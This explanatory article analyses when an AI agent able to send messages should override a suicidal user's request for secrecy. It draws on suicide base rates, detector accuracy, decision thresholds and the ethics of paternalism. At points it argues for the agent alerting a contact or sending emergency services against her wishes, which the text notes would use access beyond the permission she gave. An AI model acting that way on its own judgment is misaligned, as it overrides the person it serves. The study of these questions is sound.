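# When an AI agent must weigh a user's wishes against preventing self-harm: estimating the risk and the chance that intervening works

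## The decision an AI agent faces when a user may self-harm

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, receive messages from people who are thinking about suicide or about hurting themselves. Their makers sell them as general-purpose products, but people also use them for support. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), at the US crisis service Crisis Text Line, note in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults report asking a chatbot for mental health advice. An AI agent is a chatbot that can also act outside the conversation, for instance by sending messages or making bookings for the user. When a user may self-harm, the agent has to judge how serious the danger is, whether anything it could do would help, and how much the user's wishes should count. Suicide research, medical ethics and decision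 theory all bear on that judgement.

Anyone reading this who is thinking of suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK, or look up a local line in the Find A Helpline directory. If the danger is immediate, they can call the local emergency number.

Suppose an adult uses an assistant that can send messages on her behalf. Late one evening, she tells it that she is thinking of ending her life that night and asks it to tell no one.

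### What the agent could do

Six actions are open to the agent or to the company that runs it, listed here roughly from the least to the most intrusive:

1. Keep talking, and ask her directly about her safety.
2. Offer a crisis line.
3. Decline part of a request, for example by refusing information she could use to hurt herself while helping with everything else.
4. Alert a contact she chose earlier.
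5. Pass the conversation to human reviewers.
6. Have emergency services sent to her, which crisis workers call "active rescue" when the person has not agreed to it.

The middle of the order is debatable. Alerting a contact ranks below human review here because she chose the contact herself, whereas the reviewers who read what she wrote are strangers. Someone who would rather have a stranger read her messages than have her sister know would swap the two.

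Today's consumer chatbots can talk, offer a crisis line and decline requests without human involvement, because all of these only require text on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions, reply supportively and refer users to a crisis line for their country. The widest comparison of companies is Saltz and Leibowicz's *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for a March 2026 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI and hosted by OpenAI at its New York offices. It covers six companies' public policies as of February 2026. Anthropic runs a classifier that triggers a crisis banner in Claude. Meta supplies a safety model but lets outside developers decide whether to turn on blocking. Saltz and Leibowicz found no published self-harm policy for DeepSeek. Google's policy for Gemini, as they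 summarise it, redirects high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. But in their own February 2026 sample, Gemini replied at some length to a question about self-injury, which suggests that a written policy may not match what a user sees.

Any alert to another person goes through the company's staff. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can alert a contact only if the user has opted in and a trained reviewer has approved the alert. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected the user directly to human support. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer such cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Under a similar policy described in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company notifies police of imminent and credible risks to others, while ChatGPT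 urges users who may be a danger to themselves to seek emergency help. OpenAI may make an exception for teenagers. It wrote in *Introducing parental controls* that it was still working out when to contact emergency services if it detects an imminent threat to life and cannot reach a parent.

Unlike all of these, the assistant in the case can already contact other people, including the user's brother. An ordinary chatbot cannot text him, so nobody has to decide whether it should. The user gave the assistant this access to run her errands, however, and that permission does not obviously cover telling someone what she has just asked it to keep secret.

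### Three questions

Whether the agent should take an action depends on three things. The first is the risk, *p*, which is the probability that the user seriously harms herself within a stated period if the agent does not take the action. The second is effectiveness, *e*, the fraction of that risk the action would remove. The third is the burden, *c*, that the action places on her whether or not she was in danger, including the intrusion, the broken confidence and the loss of trust.

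How high a user's risk is and whether intervening would lower it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one and conclude that high risk requires drastic action. Even if the agent knew that a user's risk tonight was high, a crisis line would lower it only if she contacted the line or the offer steadied her. Zuromski and colleagues cite a qualitative interview study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the referral distressing. One interview study cannot give a rate, but it shows that offering help does not necessarily reduce risk. Similarly, a message to a contact lowers the risk only if he reads it in time and responds well, so it does nothing tonight if he is asleep. If she is afraid of him, the message may increase her risk, which would make *e* negative.

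The same goes for sending the police. An officer may arrive in time to save her life, but Saltz and Leibowicz also heard from people with lived experience that active rescue can be fraught, especially for members of minorities who face a higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. That fear does harm beyond the one conversation, since people who expect to be reported may stop telling anyone they are at risk, and then nobody can help them.

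The agent can reasonably ask "are you safe right now?" even of people who are very unlikely to be in danger, because the question is such a small burden. The user's request for secrecy matters mostly because it adds to the downside of intervening, although some ethical views treat it as a limit on what the agent may do at all, particularly if the user has decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this decision when making it).

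### Terms and base rates

*Suicidal ideation* means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with intent or a plan. *Self-harm* is intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the intent. Clinicians call self-injury with no wish to die *non-suicidal self-injury*. A *suicide attempt* is self-harm with at least some intent to die, and a *suicide death* is an attempt that ends in death. The woman in the case has disclosed suicidal ideation, and the agent has to estimate the chance that she will harm herself.

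Such estimates start from a base rate, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs within a stated period. The figures below for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts come from the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration runs. The figures for deaths come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the self-harm figure comes from England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey of 2023–24.

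| Outcome | Group | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | US adults | One year | About 5% |
| Self-harm without suicidal intent | Adults in England | Lifetime | About 10% |
| Suicide attempt | US adults | One year | About 0.6% |
| Suicide death | US population | One year | About 0.015% |

The self-harm figure in the table covers a whole lifetime and excludes self-harm with suicidal intent, so it isn't directly comparable with the yearly figures. The American survey covers only *serious* thoughts of suicide and will miss many people with a passive wish to be dead. All the survey figures depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

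Still, the numbers fall steeply from row to row. For every adult who reported an attempt in 2023, about eight reported serious thoughts, and there were about thirty reported attempts for each death. The period matters just as much. If attempts were spread evenly over the year, a yearly rate of 0.6% would mean fewer than two attempts per 100,000 adults on any one night. Someone who says she is thinking of ending her life *tonight* is plainly at far higher risk than that, but estimating how much higher requires data other than yearly base rates.

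### What a warning flag is worth

Suppose a company runs a detector over the conversations of 10,000 adults, 60 of whom will attempt suicide in the coming year, in line with the American base rate. Suppose also that the detector flags 80% of those 60 and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Both percentages are hypothetical.

| | Attempt within the year | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 994 | 1,042 |
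| Not flagged | 12 | 8,946 | 8,958 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 48 of 60, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 8,946 of 9,940, or 90%. To judge a new flag, a reviewer needs the *positive predictive value* (PPV) rather than either of these. The PPV is the share of flagged people in whom the outcome occurs, here 48 of 1,042, or about 4.6%. More than 95% of the people flagged would not have made an attempt that year, and each of them would bear the burden of the company's response.

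The low PPV comes mostly from the base rate, as the general formula makes clear:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same detector's PPV rises to 47% in a group in which 10% will make an attempt. In the original group, raising the specificity to 99% raises the PPV to about a third. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct for someone already in a high-risk group, and a direct disclosure like the one in the case puts the user in such a group. Yet Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

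*Calibration* is a separate property that describes how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system assigns a 5% risk to each of a thousand people and about fifty of them go on to make an attempt, it is well calibrated at that level. A detector can rank people correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it assigns a 30% risk to the flagged group above, whose true rate is 4.6%. A detector that assigned 0.6% to everyone in the table would be well calibrated but useless, because it would not identify who is at higher risk. An agent that weighs risk against the harm of intervening needs both accurate ranking and good calibration, because an inflated *p* will push it towards intrusive actions that the true risk would not justify.

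In *Canada Protocol*, Mörch, Gupta and Mishara (2019) drew up a 38-item ethical checklist for AI in mental health and suicide prevention. Among other things, they ask developers to state how far their system can act on its own, what their plan is for a suicidal crisis, and how large the system's detection errors are, in terms of precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity). For consumer chatbots, these errors remain largely unknown. Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on how well deployed products detect suicide risk as real conversations unfold.

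### How clinicians assess risk, and what a chatbot lacks

Clinicians combine several kinds of evidence when they assess a person's risk. Saltz and Leibowicz list what the person says, including indirect signs such as feeling like a burden or cut off from others, and her circumstances, such as a recent loss, isolation or access to lethal means. They also list her past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-injury, which they regard as the strongest predictor.

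Many clinicians structure the conversation with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Kelly Posner and colleagues published in 2011. It sorts ideation into five levels:

1. A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. Active but non-specific thoughts of ending one's life.
3. Active thoughts that include a method, without intent to act.
4. Active thoughts with some intent to act, but no specific plan.
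5. Active thoughts with a specific plan and the intent to carry it out.

The clinician separately records behaviour: preparations, attempts the person stopped, attempts someone or something else interrupted, and actual attempts. Self-injury without suicidal intent has its own entry.

Judging by what she has written, the woman in the case is at level 2 or above. "Tonight" suggests intent, and perhaps a plan, but she has stated neither, and the next step depends heavily on where she falls between level 2 and level 5. A clinician would ask her, and the agent can too. That is a good reason for it to keep talking with her before it considers anything more intrusive, as long as she is willing to answer and nothing she has said suggests that she has already begun to act.

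The scale gives clinicians shared terms for severity, but a person's answers don't reliably predict what they will do. Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate within the field over whether to assign people risk levels at all. Someone labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never voiced. A high-risk label may also stay with someone after the acute distress has passed, and they may be harmed by it in the psychiatric system. People can also move towards crisis and back within a single conversation.

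A chatbot has much less information than a clinician. It usually knows about earlier attempts or treatment only if the user mentions them. It cannot see whether she has been drinking or whether someone is in the next room, and in a text conversation it cannot hear her voice. An agent with access to her email and calendar might know more about her life than a doctor meeting her for the first time, but searching them for signs of risk would itself intrude on her privacy.

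A chatbot also lacks a clinician's ability to follow up with a user. A clinician can write a safety plan with her (a list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call), hand her over to a colleague in person and phone her in the morning. If she closes the app, a chatbot generally cannot tell whether she went to sleep, called a friend or hurt herself. Without knowing those outcomes, its operator cannot check whether its risk estimates were calibrated or whether its response made a difference.

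## Decision theory: how probability and effectiveness set a threshold for acting

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know if the patient is ill. Since the 1970s, decision analysts have used a threshold probability of disease, above which the expected benefits of treatment outweigh its expected harms. The same reasoning applies to an agent that does not know whether a user will hurt herself. Besides the risk *p*, the effectiveness *e* and the burden *c*, the agent needs *H*, the loss if the harm occurs, in the same units as *c*.

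### The rule

If the agent does nothing, the user comes to serious harm with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pH*. If the agent acts, it removes a fraction *e* of the risk but imposes the burden *c* whatever happens, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + *c*. Acting is better when

*p*(1 − *e*)*H* + *c* < *pH*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *H* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *eH* gives the action threshold:

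*p*\* = *c* / (*eH*)

A heavier burden raises the threshold, while a more effective action or a more serious harm lowers it. The base rate helps the agent estimate *p* but does not affect how high *p* must be before acting makes sense.

This is the medical rule in different notation. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the classic version by the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*D*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *D* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For a user who would otherwise come to harm, acting averts a share *e* of the loss *H* at a burden of *c*, so *B* = *eH* − *c*. For a user who was never in danger, acting only imposes the burden, so *D* = *c*. Substituting these gives

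1 / (1 + (*eH* − *c*)/*c*) = *c* / (*eH*).

Sinclair, Cook and colleagues reach the same expression by asking how many people a doctor would be willing to treat to prevent one bad event. In the notation used here, that number is *H*/*c*. If *H* is 1,000 and *c* is 2, then 500 alerts to users' relatives weigh as much as one case of serious harm.

### What goes into effectiveness

Effectiveness (*e*) is the product of three things: the chance that the action reaches the user, the chance that she accepts the help if it does, and the share of her risk that the help removes if accepted. Suppose the user's brother has a 50% chance of seeing the agent's message in time, she has an 80% chance of letting him help, and his help would halve her risk. Then *e* = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a crisis line would also halve her risk but she has a 10% chance of contacting it, its *e* is 0.05.

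Multiplying averages like this overstates *e* if the people in most danger are also the least likely to accept help, because the help then goes mainly to people with less risk to remove. If a trial compares everyone offered help with everyone not offered it, its result already reflects the people who declined, so multiplying that result by the acceptance rate would count them twice.

The agent should also estimate *e* and the risk over the same period. Ryen and Vimefall (2025) point out in *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* that preventing a suicide today without treating the underlying problem may only postpone it. An action can therefore have a high *e* for tonight and a low one for the year.

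If *e* is zero or negative, *p* × *e* × *H* cannot exceed a positive *c*, so no level of risk justifies the action.

### The running case with numbers

The values below are invented to illustrate the rule, with *H* set at 1,000. The expected gain from an action, compared with doing nothing, is *p* × *e* × *H* − *c*.

| Action | *c* | *e* | Threshold | Gain at *p* = 0.5% | Gain at *p* = 2% | Gain at *p* = 40% |
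|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a crisis line | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | **0.15** | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| Alert the chosen contact | 2 | 0.2 | 1% | −1 | **2** | 78 |
| Send emergency services | 20 | 0.3 | 6.7% | −18.5 | −14 | **100** |

When the risk is 0.5%, the best action is to offer a crisis line. At 2% it is to alert the contact, and at 40% it is to send emergency services.

The thresholds in the table only compare each action with doing nothing. To choose between two actions, the agent must weigh the extra risk reduction against the extra burden. Sending emergency services removes another 10% of the risk compared with alerting the contact, but adds 18 units of burden for the user, so it is better only when *p* × 0.1 × 1,000 > 18, which means a risk above 18%. Between 6.7% and 18%, sending emergency services is better than doing nothing but worse than alerting the contact. An agent that checked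 only whether an action cleared its own threshold would send emergency services to many people for whom alerting the contact was the better choice.

If the agent combines actions, it should judge each one it adds by how much further that action reduces the risk. If the brother and the police reduced her risk independently, sending the police as well would be worthwhile at a risk above about 8%. But both work mainly by getting someone to her door, so their effects probably overlap a lot. If together they reduced her risk by 30%, adding the police would be worthwhile only at a risk above 20%.

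Errors in *p* can lead the agent to a much worse choice. Suppose the user's true risk is 2% but the agent estimates 20%. At 20%, sending emergency services has a slightly higher expected gain than alerting the contact (40 against 38), so the agent sends them. At the true risk, that choice has an expected loss of 14, while alerting the contact would have had a gain of 2, so the error makes the expected result 16 units worse. Estimating 2% when the true risk is 20% makes it only 2 units worse, because alerting the contact is nearly as good as sending emergency services at that level. Larger underestimates can do far more harm. If the agent estimated 0.5% when the true risk was 40%, it would leave the user with only a crisis line, and the expected result would be about 80 units worse.

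Errors in *e* matter just as much. If emergency services removed 25% of the risk instead of 30%, they would be a better choice than the contact only when the probability of harm was above 36%. If they removed 21.8% or less, they would never be the better choice, even if harm were certain, because any gain over the contact's 20% would be too small to justify the greater burden. Deciding whether an agent should ever send the police therefore requires evidence about how much they reduce the risk, which a better risk detector cannot provide.

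### Net benefit

A threshold also makes it possible to judge a detector. *Net benefit* counts the people a detector flags correctly and subtracts those it flags wrongly, at an exchange rate that depends on the threshold:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)

TP (true positives) is the number of people flagged who would go on to harm themselves, FP (false positives) is the number flagged who would not, and *n* is the number of people screened. The exchange rate follows from the rule above, because at the threshold the good done to the share *p*\* who are in danger equals the harm done to the remaining 1 − *p*\*. With a threshold of 1%, the harm from 99 false alarms therefore equals the good from one correct alert.

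Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, derive such a threshold from example costs of 95 for a missed case of disease, 15 for a treated case and 5 for an unnecessary treatment. Treating a real case lowers the cost by 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 5.9%.

*Decision curve analysis* plots a detector's net benefit across a range of thresholds and compares it with two crude policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. The table below makes this comparison at three thresholds for the hypothetical detector from the previous section, which flagged 48 of the 60 people who would attempt suicide within a year and wrongly flagged 994 others. It takes the thresholds from the running case and treats them as yearly risks. The figures are net true positives per 10,000 people.

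| Threshold | Act on no one | Act on everyone | Act on those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (crisis line) | 0 | 40 | **46** |
| 1% (chosen contact) | 0 | −40 | **38** |
| 6.7% (emergency services) | **0** | −650 | −23 |

The detector is worth using for the crisis line and the contact but not for emergency services. It helps whenever the threshold for acting lies between the risk among people it doesn't flag (12 in 8,958, or 0.13%) and the risk among people it does (its PPV, 4.6%). If the threshold is below that range, it is better to act on everyone, and if it is above, to act on no one.

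Psychiatrists disagree about whether predicting suicide is worthwhile, partly because they have different interventions in mind. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, argue that false positives are so numerous that services should stop using risk assessment to direct interventions and try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. That makes sense for help that needs so few resources, and is so welcome, that almost every patient's risk is above the threshold for offering it. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, considered an intensive programme that needs scarce, specially trained staff. Only about three in a thousand psychiatric hospitalisations in the US veterans' health system are followed by suicide after discharge, so they thought it hard to justify the programme for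 everyone and proposed concentrating on the 5% of patients at highest risk. Even in that group, only 1.2% died by suicide within 12 months.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a positive predictive value (PPV) means little unless it is tied to a specific action. A low PPV may be acceptable if a false alarm does no harm and the help has other benefits. Patients and clinicians will weigh false alarms and missed cases differently, so they say a good tool should report a probability and allow different thresholds. They knew of no study that had tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves patient outcomes.

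### How accurate a detector needs to be

The most detailed attempt to calculate these thresholds for suicide prevention is by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, dividing them into 1,000 groups by their true risk and following them a year at a time for the rest of their lives. In the simulation, everyone flagged had an extra $76 assessment and an offer of one of two kinds of help:

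- **A safety plan with follow-up phone calls.** 99% accepted it, it reduced the risk of an attempt by 17%, and it cost $96.
- **Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT).** 90% accepted it, it reduced the risk by 53%, and it cost $1,088.

Ross and colleagues took their estimates of risk reduction from meta-analyses of randomised trials and assumed in their simulation that the reductions lasted 12 months. They counted a policy as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year in perfect health, or a longer period in worse health). They then calculated how accurate a detector would need to be at a specificity of 95%.

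| Help offered | Sensitivity needed | PPV needed for attempts | PPV needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and calls | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| CBT | 36% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

At these PPVs, more than 99% of the people flagged for phone calls could be false positives, and the calls would still be worth their cost. Ross and colleagues compared this with ordinary preventive medicine, where American guidelines recommend anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds a threshold between 0.6% and 2%. They judged that several existing prediction models were accurate enough to justify the calls.

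Their sensitivity analyses roughly match *c*/(*eH*). Halving the effect of the calls doubled the required PPV from 0.8% to 1.6%, while halving or doubling the population's risk hardly changed it. Halving acceptance of CBT raised the required PPV only from 1.65% to about 1.8%, because patients who declined did not add to the cost of the therapy. Similarly, if most of the burden of an agent's offer falls only on people who accept it, a low acceptance rate reduces how much good the offer does without making it a bad idea. But an alert sent against the user's wishes burdens her whether or not anyone helps her.

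Putting the study's costs and effects into *c*/(*eH*) and solving for *H* gives about $130,000 for each attempt prevented, for both the calls and the therapy. The calculation allows almost nothing for the burdens an agent should worry about most, because *c* is the cost to the health system. A broader version adds patients' time and lost earnings, but neither version includes lost trust or the distress of a wrong accusation. Ross and colleagues found no data from primary care on harms such as stigma. If being flagged for the calls caused each patient distress equivalent to another $170 in cost, the required PPV would double.

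The effectiveness figures may be optimistic too. Most of the trials involved people who had come to an emergency department, often after an attempt, and the help may do less for people whom software picks out of a waiting list. Ross and colleagues therefore recommended pilots and called large-scale use premature. An agent also can't apply their yearly thresholds to a single night, but it can apply the principle that a detector with a low PPV can be good enough to justify gently offering help while being far from good enough to justify forcing it.

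### Asking before acting

The agent can also seek more information. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, and test first if it is in between.

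For a chatbot, the test is a question, such as whether the user has a plan and means to act on it tonight. Suppose the agent currently puts her risk at 9.6%, so its best action is to alert the contact, for an expected gain of 17.2. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance her answer will raise the estimate to 40%, and an 80% chance it will lower it to 2%. If the estimate rises, the agent sends emergency services, for an expected gain of 100. If the estimate falls, the agent alerts the contact, for an expected gain of 2. The expected gain from asking first is therefore 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. This is 4.4 units more than the gain from acting without asking, and far outweighs the trivial burden of the question.

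All of that value comes from the chance that her answer will change what the agent does. If every likely answer left her risk between 5% and 15%, the agent would alert her brother regardless, so asking her would not improve this decision, though she might still be glad someone had asked.

Concealment and delay both reduce the value of asking. *Psychiatry in the Digital Age* notes that patients often hide or deny suicidal thoughts. If half of the users who would have disclosed a plan deny having one, a denial lowers the estimate only to about 6% instead of 2%, and the question is worth half as much. If the user has already hurt herself, time spent on questions makes everything that follows less effective, so the agent is above the test-treatment threshold and should urge her to get emergency help at once.

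### One conversation or a policy for millions

A company that trains an agent is deciding about everyone who will ever send it a message like the woman's, whereas a friend who received her message would be deciding about her alone. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this difference can change the right answer. Because today's artificial agents are not morally responsible for what they do, she treats them as proxies for people. Her *moral proxy problem* is whether an agent should be a proxy for an individual, such as its user or the kind of person it replaces, or for those who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators.

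Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves no one. The gamble saves more people on average (1.5), but many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If someone must set a rule for a hundred such cases, however, always gambling will save 150 people on average instead of 100, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. At that scale, insisting on the certain rescue looks unreasonable.

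The illustrative numbers produce a similar conflict. Suppose 100,000 users each have a 10% risk of serious harm. Sending emergency services instead of alerting their contacts would reduce the number seriously harmed from 8,000 to 7,000. But it would also impose an extra burden of 18 units on each user, or 1.8 million in total, which is equivalent to 1,800 cases of serious harm. A counsellor with one such client might reasonably call an ambulance anyway, because she dreads the worst outcome. If the same company made her choice a rule, and the assumed values were right, it would almost certainly do more harm than good.

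Thoma argues that designing agents to act for individuals respects reasonable disagreement about risk and avoids making users responsible for choices they would never have made, but can lead to worse results overall. Designing them for the population, however, gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make. She also argues that designers cannot avoid choosing between the two by saying that everyone shares the responsibility, because they have to frame the decision one way or the other before they can analyse it.

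Her argument assumes that the cases are independent, but what an agent does in one conversation can make other users less willing to confide in it, an effect that is missed by looking at only one conversation. At a risk of 40%, sending emergency services gains 22 units more per person than alerting the person's contact. But suppose that for every 100 people the agent sent them to, 29 others at the same risk heard about it, said nothing and lost the 78 units that an alert to their contact would have brought them. The policy would then do worse than alerting contacts, because those 29 people would lose 2,262 units in total and the 100 would gain only 2,200.

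Averaging over many conversations also doesn't correct a mistake that every copy of the agent shares. If a company overestimates how much police intervention helps, it repeats the error in every conversation where the estimate matters. This is a reason to test an intrusive action on a small scale before introducing it widely. There is still a strong case for setting thresholds as a policy, because the company is in effect setting one even if it doesn't mean to. The policy can take individual differences into account, for instance by letting users choose in advance whom the agent may contact and when.

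### Whose attitude to risk

The rule *p* × *e* × *H* > *c* is risk-neutral, meaning it depends only on the average result and not on how widely the possible results are spread. Most people are not risk-neutral. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) summarises lottery experiments in which between 56% and 81% of participants preferred safer options to gambles with a higher average payoff. The report, which the research group Rethink Priorities produced with OpenAI funding, is about what attitude to risk an AI agent should have when it acts for someone else.

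They describe two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should take risks as she would. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to produce good outcomes, so its developer may set its attitude to risk, much as an investment firm offers customers a few ready-made portfolios. "Deference with guardrails" falls between these, with the agent following the user's attitude to risk unless it is unreasonable. An assistant that sends email in the user's name looks like a proxy agent, which would favour deferring to her. But she may want it to treat risk quite differently when she might harm herself than when it is booking a restaurant.

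Making the agent cautious does not settle the matter either. Thoma, like Clatterbuck and colleagues, cites the philosopher Lara Buchak's proposal that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, we should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. One standard version does this by weighting the better result of a gamble by the square of its probability. This lowers the risk above which emergency services are a better choice than the contact from 18% to just under 10%, because the worst outcome is the user's death or serious injury.

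That calculation treats the burden of 20 as certain. Suppose instead that 15 of the 20 units represent a 1.5% chance that the visit ends in a harm as serious as the one the agent is trying to prevent. The average burden is the same, but a risk-averse agent now has two terrible outcomes to avoid, and the switching point rises back to about 17%. Two people who consider themselves cautious could therefore disagree about whether the agent should act, if one fears suicide most and the other fears the police most.

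Clatterbuck and colleagues also ask whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake or as a way of getting what they want. If it is only a means, the user loses nothing when the agent takes a gamble she would have refused and it turns out well. If she values it for its own sake, the agent has wronged her by exposing her to the risk, even if the police never come to her door. In that case, deferring to her requires knowing her attitude to risk, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's hypothetical choices do not predict their actual ones. A preference she states calmly and well in advance, about this specific situation, is probably better evidence than anything an agent could infer from how she invests or travels.

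### Can one scale hold both harms?

One objection to setting a threshold this way is that nobody can say how many broken confidences equal one death. Health economists have no ready answer. Ryen and Vimefall found only 16 economic evaluations of suicide prevention published between 2000 and 2023 that counted deaths averted, and none used a measure designed to capture the harm of a broken confidence. Some reported a cost per suicide or attempt prevented, some used quality-adjusted life years, and a few used the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

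But an agent that acts at some levels of risk and not at others is already weighing how bad an intervention is (*c*) against how bad serious harm is (*H*), and leaving the numbers unstated only makes that judgment harder to examine. Rearranging the formula gives *c*/*H* = *p*\* × *e*. If an agent alerts contacts only above a 5% risk, and the alerts remove 20% of that risk, it is behaving as if 100 alerts were as bad as one case of serious harm.

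A rough estimate of the burden can be enough. Suppose people agree only that the burden of alerting a contact lies between 1 and 10 on a scale where serious harm is 1,000. The threshold then lies between 0.5% and 5%, and their disagreement matters only when the risk falls within that range. At a risk of 0.2% the agent should not send the alert, and at 10% it should. Even without a common scale, the agent can rule out any action that does not reduce the risk and any action that achieves less than another while intruding more.

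The scale can also reflect the user's own values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harm it prevents. If the woman minds intrusion three times as much as the illustrative numbers assume, the threshold for alerting her brother rises from 1% to 3%, and the threshold for calling emergency services instead rises from 18% to 54%.

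The objection is hardest to answer when it concerns her right to decide rather than how much she would mind. If she is entitled to keep the matter private while she has decision-making capacity, then no value of *p* × *e* × *H*, however large, can outweigh her refusal, and representing that refusal as a higher *c* would misdescribe it. The calculation can still rule out actions that would not help her, but whether the agent may impose one that would help is an ethical question.

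## Ethical arguments: when a user's wishes should prevail

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if he only risks falling, people should warn him and then let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly.

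The woman who asks her assistant to tell no one is a harder case because, unlike the man on the bridge, she may want the harm. She may also be in the kind of state for which Mill made an exception. Later writers have disagreed mostly about how far that exception extends and whether there should be others.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. *Soft* paternalism allows this only when the choice may not be truly voluntary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defended this view in *Harm to Self* (1986), counted ignorance, pressure, drink and passing emotion among the things that make a choice less voluntary. He required a choice to be more voluntary when the harm was more serious and less reversible, and he allowed temporary intervention to find out whether a choice was voluntary. On this view, a passer-by may stop a stranger who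 seems about to kill herself for long enough to learn whether her choice is voluntary, but may not keep stopping her if it is.

*Hard* paternalism allows people to override voluntary choices too. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (Lundahl, 2025) defines it as coercing a patient who is competent to decide, for the patient's own benefit. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends a version of it. She argues that people make predictable reasoning errors that lead them to defeat their own long-term aims, as many smokers do, and that the state may stop them if the measure works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient one available. That reasoning supports intervening when someone had plans for next month and abandoned them only this evening. It gives much less support for overriding someone whose considered aim is to die, because coercion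 would no longer serve her own ends.

In *The Case Against Suicide Prevention* (1986), the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz objected to coercion, but not to offering help to people who want it. He thought that a psychiatrist who takes responsibility for preventing a patient's suicide will also claim the power to control her. Lundahl describes a similar pressure in present-day psychiatry, where clinicians who fear complaints or lawsuits after a suicide admit or coerce patients partly to protect themselves. A company that fears lawsuits over its chatbot has the same incentive to call the police too often. But a strict ban on coercion would protect a wish someone formed an hour ago while drunk as much as one held for years, and few people would want their friends to treat the two alike.

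### Is the risk of suicide enough?

Mental health laws in most countries let doctors detain and treat someone with a mental illness who seems likely to attempt suicide, whether or not she has decision-making capacity. Callaghan, Ryan and Kerridge (2013), in *Risk of suicide is insufficient warrant for coercive treatment for mental illness*, argue that this is wrong. Their argument has four premises:

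1. An adult with capacity may refuse medical treatment for any reason or none, even if she will probably die as a result.
2. Mental illness does not in itself remove capacity, and many people with a mental illness retain it, so they should have the same right.
3. Neither a person's "vulnerability" nor the fact that the feared outcome is suicide justifies an exception.
4. Even if preventing suicide did justify coercion, doctors cannot tell who will die, so they would have to coerce a great many people who were not going to.

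On one view, the law should permit coercive treatment only when someone lacks the capacity, even with support, to decide about her own health risks.

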